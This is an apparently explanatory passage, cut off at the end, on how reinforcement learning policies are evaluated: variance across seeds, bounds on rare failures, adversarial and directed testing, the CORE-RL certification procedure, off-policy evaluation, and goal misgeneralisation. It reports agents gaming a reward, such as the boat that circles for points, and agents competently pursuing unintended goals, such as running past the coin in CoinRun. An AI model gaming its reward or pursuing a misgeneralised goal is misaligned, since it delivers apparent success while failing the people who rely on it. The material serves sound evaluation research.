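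The agent circled in a lagoon where the same three targets kept reappearing. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so a table of scores would have ranked it above people who finished the race. Its worst episodes might well have scored highly too, because the circling reliably earned points.

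Google DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a side effect of *reward shaping*, in which designers make learning easier by giving an agent some reward before it reaches the goal. In this game, the points for targets changed which policy was best. Circling was not an error in learning, and a better training algorithm would probably have found it sooner.

Watching one episode or counting finished races would have revealed the problem. Testers do not have to use the same measure as the training program. A reward for finishing may come too rarely for an agent to learn from, but a tester can still count finishes easily.

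A graph of returns can also make a poor strategy look like successful learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained agents to propel a simulated swimmer. Videos showed that an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming properly. That return was higher than the average for three of the four algorithms they tested. They recommended that researchers publish demonstrations of a policy along with its returns.

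A mathematical result suggests that careful reward design cannot remove this risk entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a true reward and its substitute *unhackable* if no policy change can raise the return on the substitute while lowering the true return. The paper proves that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn. This worst-case result does not imply that training will find a harmful policy, and the paper also shows that useful unhackable pairs exist for limited sets of policies.

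A reward can also match what its designers want and still harm others. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that such systems changed users' preferences to make users more predictable, and pushed them towards more extreme content. The company would record more clicks whether or not users were harmed. Even when a reward correctly accounts for everyone affected, a policy can learn the wrong goal from it.

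### One network out of many

Training involves many random choices, including the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries. A number called the *random seed* determines the random numbers used to make these choices. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs on a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical networks. Five runs with different seeds produced five different networks, whose returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7 per cent of the mean.

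Differences between seeds can be large enough to mislead researchers. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to make such a split, so the p-value would mean little if they had picked an unusually striking one. But a team that trained only five networks could have ended up with either group. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

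For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Papers typically reported 3 to 10 runs, but the usual summary, the median score across games, became reliable only with about 50 to 100. Few teams could do that many, so the paper recommended reporting a range of uncertainty and the full distribution of scores. It also proposed the *interquartile mean*, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, because it gives stable results with far fewer runs.

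The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms across many games, but it can discard the failed runs that a safety assessor needs to see. Patterson and colleagues found rare, disastrous training runs in nearly every environment where they tested DQN, the type of algorithm behind the Atari agents. In one environment, a few of the trained agents jumped off a cliff at the start of every episode. In another, about 5 per cent of runs failed badly. A researcher who trains ten networks there has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that the algorithm is better and more consistent than it is.

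Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects results from a single seed: "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote." Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most experiments, after measuring how the uncertainty in the mean score fell as they added seeds. The margin of error was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a misleadingly narrow range because the first few runs happened to agree.

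*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and estimated the probability that a new training run would succeed. When all 50 runs succeeded, the estimated range was 92.9 to 100 per cent. This range is more informative than an average score for someone about to train a network. By contrast, the Craftax study from the same year used three seeds.

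All of these methods measure how well an algorithm works, but people deploy one particular network. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained agent to an individual rat. When they trained 50 agents on Mountain Car, the average performance over time did not match any single agent's. An average over seeds can help a company that retrains its policy every month predict what the next training run will produce, but it is a poor guide to the network the company is using today.

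Thousands of test episodes with the network to be deployed are much better evidence about it than the results of nine other networks. They would quickly reveal an agent that always jumps off a cliff. Two networks that have almost the same mean return but fail in different rare situations are harder to tell apart, and averaging their results makes this even harder.

Choosing the best of several networks also introduces a bias. Suppose ten networks all have a true mean return of 100, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten results will be about 108 on average, although the chosen network is no better than the others. Clary and colleagues warn that such selection can also favour erratic networks, because their results vary more and so are more likely to be very high by luck. They suggest, among other remedies, testing the chosen network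 again and using the new scores.

Even a single training run produces many candidates, because developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints. For the two DQN variants in that study, the return of a typical run still had a standard deviation between 5 and 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints. A deployed policy uses one checkpoint, so its developers need to test that checkpoint on episodes they did not use to choose it.

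## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of trials

Running a chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes shows how often it fails, as long as failures are common enough to appear in the test. The most important failures may happen only once in thousands of episodes, so a test of ordinary length will usually contain none of them.

### What a clean test record proves

A policy's failure rate, p, is the probability that an episode drawn from stated conditions ends in a defined failure. If the episodes are independent, the chance of running n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy with a 5 per cent failure rate therefore has about a 4.8 per cent chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure.

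The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had exactly a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Bounding the failure rate at 5 per cent takes 59 episodes without a failure, 1 per cent takes 299, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. InnoCube's network settled the satellite on all six repetitions of one turn, but with so few trials the upper bound on its failure rate for that turn is still 39 per cent.

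The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test, not the particular policy. If a developer submits twenty policies that each fail in 1 per cent of episodes, about one will complete 299 episodes without failing. A developer who retrains and retests until a policy passes has therefore proved much less than the bound suggests.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If neither the policy nor the simulator is random, 59 runs from the same starting position are one run repeated 59 times. Six turns by one satellite on one day are a less extreme case, but they are still not fully independent because they share the same temperature, wheels and other conditions.

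Finally, each condition has to occur as often in testing as it will in use. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 test trips without failure, all in dry weather, but a tenth of its trips in use will be in rain, and it tips over on half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 5 per cent, five times the 1 per cent bound. More clean trips in dry weather would make the bound more misleading, because they would lower it without changing the failure rate in use.

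Even when all this holds, confirming very low failure rates by testing is impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of good driving. To justify using the car, the company has to show that it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, which by the formula takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 miles per hour would need almost seven years to cover that distance, and the company would have to start again whenever it retrained the policy.

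### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested five networks trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each episode started from a different standing pose and counted as a failure if the humanoid fell, defined as its head dropping below 70 centimetres. After just under 300,000 training episodes, the median network fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone testing this network with randomly chosen starting poses would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. A test of 10,000 episodes would include no falls about 91 per cent of the time.

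A tester who knew which starting poses were dangerous could try those first. A second network could learn to predict falls, but the finished policy falls too rarely to provide examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the policy's training, when earlier versions of the network fell much more often. Their *failure predictor* learned from the last 200,000 training episodes to estimate the probability of a fall, given the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random variation in the agent's actions at the time.

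The search program then drew 10,000 poses at random, scored them all with the predictor, and ran the policy only from the pose with the highest score. It repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. Scoring a pose is much faster than simulating an episode, so the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. On a second task, driving a simulated car around unfamiliar tracks without hitting a wall, the search reduced the median from 1,000 episodes to 5.

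A simpler search reran the poses that had caused falls in training. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall on the humanoid. For one of the five networks it found none, although that network still fell from other poses. Developers often check that a new version passes a list of old failures, and this result suggests that passing is weak evidence that the underlying fault is gone.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

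One fall in 33 episodes does not mean that the humanoid falls 3 per cent of the time, because the search program had picked the most dangerous poses it could find. *Importance sampling* corrects for this kind of selection. The tester runs difficult cases more often than they occur in use and then gives each result a smaller weight:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

Here x_i is the starting condition of episode i, p(x_i) is the probability of that condition in deployment, and q(x_i) is the probability that the tester would choose it. C_i is 1 if the episode ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

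For example, suppose that 1 pose in 100 is hard, that the humanoid falls from 1 per cent of hard poses, and that it never falls from the rest. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 random episodes would contain one fall on average. If the tester starts half of the 10,000 episodes from hard poses, there will be about 50 falls. Hard poses are 50 times as common in this test as in use, so the tester counts each fall as one-fiftieth of a fall. The estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but it is based on about 50 falls instead of one, so luck affects it much less.

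Uesato and colleagues proved that the most efficient test samples each starting condition in proportion to how common it is multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two poses are equally common, one with a 1 per cent chance of a fall should be tested ten times as often as one with a 0.01 per cent chance. Using the predictor's estimates of these probabilities, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Measuring the failure rate still took hundreds of times as many episodes as finding one failure, because the measurement has to account for every kind of failure, not just the first one found.

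The method also helped Uesato and colleagues choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid network saved during training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank them. The checkpoint chosen using the importance-weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate rose and fell as training continued, so the last checkpoint was not the best.

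The predictor is useful only if weaker versions of a policy fail in similar ways to the finished one. It does not have to estimate how much better the finished policy is. If every pose has become a hundred times safer, the ranking of poses is unchanged, so the search is too. But the predictor can miss failures that first appear late in training. A humanoid that has learned a quick recovery step, for example, might now trip from poses in which its slower predecessors stood still. The predictor would rate those poses as safe, so the tester would rarely try them.

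In the example with hard and easy poses, a fall from an easy pose would count for about 2 and a fall from a hard one for 0.02. If the policy has an unsuspected weakness on easy poses, most tests will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while the few that include it will give one that is far too high. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates were too stable for the predictor to have missed much, and they checked them against 20 million random episodes. This check is good evidence for the humanoid, but nobody could repeat it on a physical robot. They suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

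A buyer with black-box access cannot use this method without the vendor's help, because it depends on records from training.

### Directed testing of driving policies

Testers were searching for failures long before deep reinforcement learning. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, mention work from 1992 that looked for weaknesses in autonomous vehicle controllers using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most promising test cases and varies them. A later method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely collisions by controlling simulated pedestrians and errors in the car's sensors. Kuutti and colleagues object that the pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions it found, so testers could learn little about the car from them.

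Their own experiment tested two networks that follow another car on a motorway and try to stay two seconds behind it. One had learned by imitation and the other by deep reinforcement learning (DRL). Neither collided in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests. The imitation network looked safer because it never came closer than 1.7 seconds to the car in front, while the DRL network came within 1.1 seconds.

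Kuutti and colleagues then trained the lead car to cause a collision, limiting its speed, acceleration and braking to keep its behaviour plausible. Its reward grew as the gap behind it shrank, so it could learn from near misses before it had caused any crashes. Uesato and colleagues needed weaker versions of the policy because they had only a record of falls and non-falls.

In 50,000 episodes against each network, the lead car caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the DRL network. All 16 happened when the lead car could drive faster than any car in the DRL network's training. Whenever the imitation network was more than two seconds behind, it sped up to close the gap, even if the lead car was already braking.

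The contrast with the ordinary tests is a little unfair, because the directed tests ran for more than 8,000 simulated hours in total. Against the imitation network, the lead car needed about 250 to 1,030 episodes to cause a first collision, depending on its speed limits. At up to five minutes each, that is roughly 20 to 85 hours, longer than the whole ordinary test. The directed tests were better at exposing the fault, and they reversed the ranking of the two networks.

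Nobody knows how often real drivers behave like the trained lead car, so the 11,227 collisions cannot be weighted to give a risk per mile. They are still useful for comparing policies and finding faults to repair. A later section covers less ordinary ways in which trained opponents have defeated policies.

### How CORE-RL certifies a sealed policy

A buyer who has neither the training records nor the weights can still count failures. GS and colleagues turned this into a procedure, CORE-RL, that ends in a certificate for a stated range of conditions. It works in four steps:

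1. The buyer defines failure. An episode fails if the policy does not complete its task *or* if its total safety cost exceeds a budget.
2. The buyer runs the policy for a fixed number of episodes, 10,000 in the experiments, and counts the failures. An exact binomial formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts the count into an upper limit on the failure rate.
3. The buyer repeats this with different amounts of noise in the policy's observations and in the actions it sends. The main experiments used three levels of each, or nine combinations.
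4. The buyer certifies each combination whose upper limit is no more than 5 per cent. The certified combinations form the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the buyer has found the policy reliable enough to use.

Combining task completion and safety in one outcome prevents a policy from passing by meeting only one of the two requirements. A robot that falls over immediately will never exceed its safety budget, and one that ignores the budget may complete every task. In one of the experiments, a network controlling a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5 per cent of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8 per cent.

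The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the clean-record formula to tests that contain failures. With k failures in n episodes, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would be unlikely. At the 90 per cent confidence that GS and colleagues use, showing that a policy meets a 5 per cent limit takes 45 episodes if none fail. If one fails, the buyer needs 77 episodes in total. Ten failures raise the total to 306, and 100 raise it to 2,275, because distinguishing a policy just below the limit from one just above it takes a lot of evidence.

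Testing nine combinations gives an unreliable policy nine chances to pass by luck. GS and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 10 per cent error equally among the combinations, allowing about 1.1 per cent for each.

They applied the procedure to three simulated robots from a public benchmark: the four-legged robot, a car and a simple robot called Point. Each had four networks, trained with two standard algorithms (PPO and TRPO), both with and without a Lagrangian penalty on safety cost. Only two of the twelve networks passed without any noise. Both came from TRPO with the penalty, and the car's network from the same method narrowly missed, with an upper limit of 5.1 per cent. The failure rates of these three networks under random noise, which GS and colleagues scaled to the full range of each observation and action, were as follows:

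| Noise | Four-legged robot | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81% | 4.60% | 2.87% |
| 5% in actions | 13.12% | 4.44% | 3.10% |
| 10% in actions | 36.00% | 4.35% | 2.96% |
| 5% in observations | 91.98% | 74.06% | 38.89% |
| 10% in observations | 92.00% | 83.38% | 67.39% |

The four-legged robot had the best result without noise and the worst with it, so a buyer who tested only under ideal conditions would have chosen the one of the three most sensitive to noise. Changing the car's mass and friction by a quarter made little difference, but even a mild change in the layout of the objects around it raised its failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 per cent.

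### What the certificate leaves out

None of the three networks passed at any noise level tested, and the lowest level in the grid was 5 per cent of the full range. Many real sensors are more accurate than that. A buyer whose sensors have an error of 0.5 per cent cannot tell from these results whether the robot would fail in 1 per cent of episodes or in 80 per cent. Testing a finer grid would show which, but it would require more episodes and a stricter limit for each combination.

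Results near the 5 per cent limit also switch easily between pass and fail. The car failed certification without noise but passed with either level of noise in its actions. The three failure rates differ by no more than chance would explain, so the noise probably did not make the car safer. Similarly, in the detailed results from GS and colleagues, the car passed in all six combinations with a delay of two or five steps and in none without a delay, although they describe it as unreliable when its actions arrive late. The delayed car earned less reward, about 19 instead of 23, but had slightly fewer failures. A buyer would learn more from the failure rates than from a map of passes and fails.

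In one test, GS and colleagues used what they misleadingly call bounded adversarial noise, which should mean disturbances chosen to do the most harm. The car failed in 4.7 per cent of episodes with such noise of size 0.06 in its observations, but in 56 per cent with uniform random noise of size 0.05. Worst-case noise must do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either the two sizes are measured on different scales or the attack was weak. In both cases, the resulting certificate does not protect against a capable attacker.

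The safety budget has an even larger effect. GS and colleagues trained the penalised networks to keep their average cost below 25 but certified them with a budget of 100 per episode. Under the adversarial noise, the four-legged robot's upper limit averaged 3.2 per cent with a budget of 100, 38 per cent with 50 and 80 per cent with 25. With a budget of 100, an episode with a cost of 101 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000, so the buyer still needs a tail measure to know how bad the failures are.

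The procedure also gives a lower limit on the average reward, but this limit is nearly meaningless for two of the robots. The Point robot earned about 22 on average over 10,000 episodes, and the certified minimum for that average was −278. The formula allows for returns anywhere in a range of about 20,000 points, judging by the published figures, which makes the limit very loose for a robot whose returns are small.

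GS and colleagues suggest that buyers could save effort by starting with a few episodes and adding more only while certification still looks possible. This would weaken the guarantee if the buyer used the same formula at every check. For example, a policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has about a 10 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 45 episodes with no failures. If the buyer checks again after 77 and 105 episodes, and accepts the policy as soon as it passes, that chance rises to almost 18 per cent. To avoid this, buyers can fix the number of episodes in advance or use a stricter limit designed for repeated checks.

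Even if all 10,000 episodes succeeded, they would not rule out rare failures. The upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 2,200 for each of the nine combinations. The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes would probably pass without falling.

### A simulator's failure rate

All the failure rates so far come from simulators. Each applies to a policy in a particular simulator, and running more simulated episodes can only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

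InnoCube's simulation, for example, left out the delay in the satellite's wheels. The policy worked despite the delay, but a different policy could have completed 2,995 simulated turns without a failure and still been unable to handle it. If the delay occurred in 1 per cent of real turns and caused a failure in half of those, the real failure rate would be 0.5 per cent, five times the 0.1 per cent bound. Another million simulated turns would not have revealed the problem, because none would have included the delay.

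Developers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulation, as Djebko and colleagues did for InnoCube. GS and colleagues add noise partly because it imitates some of the differences without requiring a new simulator. This works for differences that someone has thought of. Random noise that changes at every step also imitates some common faults poorly, such as a sensor stuck at one value. GS and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their procedure in a real deployment.

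If the physical machine completes 59 trials without a failure under the conditions of use, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its real failure rate is below 5 per cent, however inaccurate the simulator is. Directed search can make real trials more informative by finding failures in simulation that engineers can then try to reproduce on the machine. A few attempts may settle whether a failure is real or an artefact of the simulator. Engineers have no equally easy way to check whether a simulator is right when it shows no failures.

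### When nobody can run a trial

For some policies, researchers cannot run even 59 real trials. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and drugs whose doses they adjust over several days. Researchers can train a policy on hospital records to recommend these doses, but they cannot ethically try an unproven policy on patients to measure how many die. Instead, they can try to use records of doctors' decisions to estimate how the policy would have performed, which is called *off-policy evaluation*.

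Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the main methods. The most direct is importance sampling again, with each patient's record weighted by

$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' way of choosing, and each fraction compares how likely the two were to give the recorded dose at step t. Uesato and colleagues needed one fraction per episode because they only changed the starting condition. Here there is one for every decision, and multiplying them makes the weights extremely uneven.

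Suppose a sepsis policy sets a dose every four hours for two days, making 12 decisions, and that doctors would choose the same dose half the time. Only 1 patient in 2¹², or 4,096, will have received exactly the treatment the policy recommends. Out of 10,000 records, about 2.4 will match on average. Each matching record has a weight of 4,096, and the others have zero. If three patients match, the estimated death rate is 0 per cent if none died, 41 per cent if one died and 123 per cent if all three died. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients prevents estimates above 100 per cent, but the estimate still depends on only three patients.

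Deshmukh and colleagues note that weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point usually makes the estimates steadier. This helps little when the outcome is survival, which is known only at the end. Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, avoids weights by learning from the records to predict the return that follows each action. It can use every patient, but it can be badly wrong about treatments that few of them received, which may be the ones that distinguish the new policy from what doctors already do. *Doubly robust* methods combine weights with predictions and give the right answer, given enough records, if either part is accurate, but they cannot provide evidence about a treatment that nobody in the records received.

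Doctors also respond to things they never write down, and more records do not solve this problem. If they give the highest doses to patients who look especially ill, high doses will appear to cause deaths, and a policy that avoids high doses will look safer than it is. The pneumonia model that Lipton describes was misleading about patients with asthma for a similar reason.

Deshmukh and colleagues propose training policies to be easier to evaluate. They run the policy in a few chosen scenarios and train a second network to predict from the results how well the policy will do in others. They also penalise the policy in training when this prediction is wrong. They prove that, with a fixed predictor, a stronger penalty can never increase the policy's expected return and may reduce it, so they train the predictor and the policy together. They report smaller evaluation errors with competitive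 returns in experiments on games and simulated robots.

The approach could be useful where a simulator or a safe test site is available. However, it reduces error in estimating the policy's expected return, which a rare but disastrous failure may hardly change. Training the predictor also requires returns from the environment where the policy will be used, or from a trustworthy substitute, and neither is available for a sepsis policy.

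## Good test results from a policy that has learned the wrong goal

A tester may need thousands of episodes, or a good search program, to find a rare failure. But a policy can also pass every test and then fail in most episodes after deployment because it has learned a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

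### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. In training, a scripted partner often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered skilfully around obstacles as it accumulated penalties, even though its input included the rewards it had just received.

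This failure differs from a loss of competence. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that is stuck or moves at random in this world usually ends with a return of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the wrong partner ended well below zero because it was skilled at following.

A misgeneralised goal also differs from a faulty reward, like the one that kept the racing boat circling for points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its reward once the situation changes. Testers had to measure something other than points to detect the boat's problem, but they can use the same measure to detect the agent that follows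 its partner, provided they change the partner.

### Tests that cannot separate two goals

CoinRun is a simple platform game that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same return on these levels, so a policy's success on them can't show which goal it has learned, however often it succeeds.

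A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The lemma establishes only that this is possible. Langosco and colleagues expect the result to depend on which goal is easier for the network to learn, for example because it relies on simpler image features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often.

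The learned and intended goals do not have to match perfectly in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

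Longer episodes can sometimes reveal that a policy has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no reward themselves. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Tests limited to 25 steps would not have revealed this problem, which did not occur in agents trained on episodes of 100 steps.

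### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues present their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

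"Go to the end wall" would explain this behaviour just as well as "go right". To distinguish between these goals, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same network had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

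The 100,000 training levels varied widely in layout, but this did not help, because the coin's position relative to the end never changed. When the team placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents did much better.

A success rate can suggest that an agent has partly learned the intended task when it does little better than a program making random rightward moves. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.50 per cent, by running into it on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent jumped against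 the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

The team's own method raised the figure to 71.70 per cent after a person chose which of two images showed the real goal and the agent trained further on the new kind of level. The result is hard to check because the algorithm belongs to the company where some of the team work and is not public.

Saying that the agents ignore the coin may also be slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that.

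This evidence does not show how common the problem is in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, although the agent that followed its partner came from a project with other aims.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a network on one task and then on another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of the earlier goal.

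Brown and Young's agents moved through randomly generated mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, using pictures of the maze as input. Each training maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of all 12 agents further on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

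They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. The 24 test objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing one object over another, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system for rating chess players. Every object gets a score V for each agent, and the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

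$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points, for instance, means a probability of about 76 per cent that the agent will choose the higher-scoring object. Such scores can fit an agent's choices only if those choices are consistent. If an agent usually picks crosses over rings and rings over diamonds, it must also usually pick crosses over diamonds. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest. This average leaves out near-ties and covers a larger group of 298 agents, including some whose training mazes contained a second object that gave no reward.

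An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents trained without the extra object, preferences for features of the first goal persisted even when the second goal lacked them.

When the two goals shared a feature, earlier training also interfered with later training. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it preferred crosses much less strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

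### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. From these numbers it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the probability that the agent reaches A, when it could also reach B or neither, is

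$$P(A)=\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}$$

Each simulated stage of training raises the value of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed target. A fitted table sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. Crosses, for example, gain value more than five times as fast as black, the colour of the maze walls.

A simplified version with a target of 2, equally fast learning for all features and no effects between them reproduces the main findings:

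| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross is only 1 point short of its target. Red and cross each gain half a point. All three agents value a red cross at 2, so a test with only that object would not reveal any difference between them. But given a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent in the top row would favour the cross, the one in the middle row would have no preference, and the one in the bottom row would favour the diamond.

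The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions. The prediction error in the table below is the gap between predicted and observed choices for agents whose training histories they had held out. An error of 0 would be a perfect prediction.

| Model | More frequent choice predicted | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 0.153 |
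| Ignores the order of training | 87.10% | 0.155 |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.28% | 0.207 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | – | 0.368 |

The percentages slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Brown and Young calculated them on the same data they used to fit the models. When they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent. The error on held-out histories is more reassuring, since it is almost the same as on the fitted data. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

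Knowing the whole training history clearly helps, but knowing its order adds very little on average. Brown and Young found, however, that order matters when two goals share a feature, and they suggest that their model does not yet fully capture this effect.

They hope this work will help explain how large AI systems acquire values through several stages of training. Their evidence is still far from doing so, because it covers only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages and a single training run for each agent. Even the finding that shape usually matters more than colour may not carry over to similar tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape.

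The method also needs a list of the relevant features and the measured choices of many similar agents, and a company with one warehouse robot has neither. The experiment still gives that company good reason to ask what its robot learned before the latest round of training, because success on the current task does not show that the earlier goals are gone.

### Training where the policy falls furthest short

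Placing the coin at random in a few training levels fixed the CoinRun agents, but someone first had to think of moving the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that search automatically for levels that expose a wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that fails in all of them loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within a margin of 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. The researchers prove that such a policy exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels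 is no larger than training's margin.

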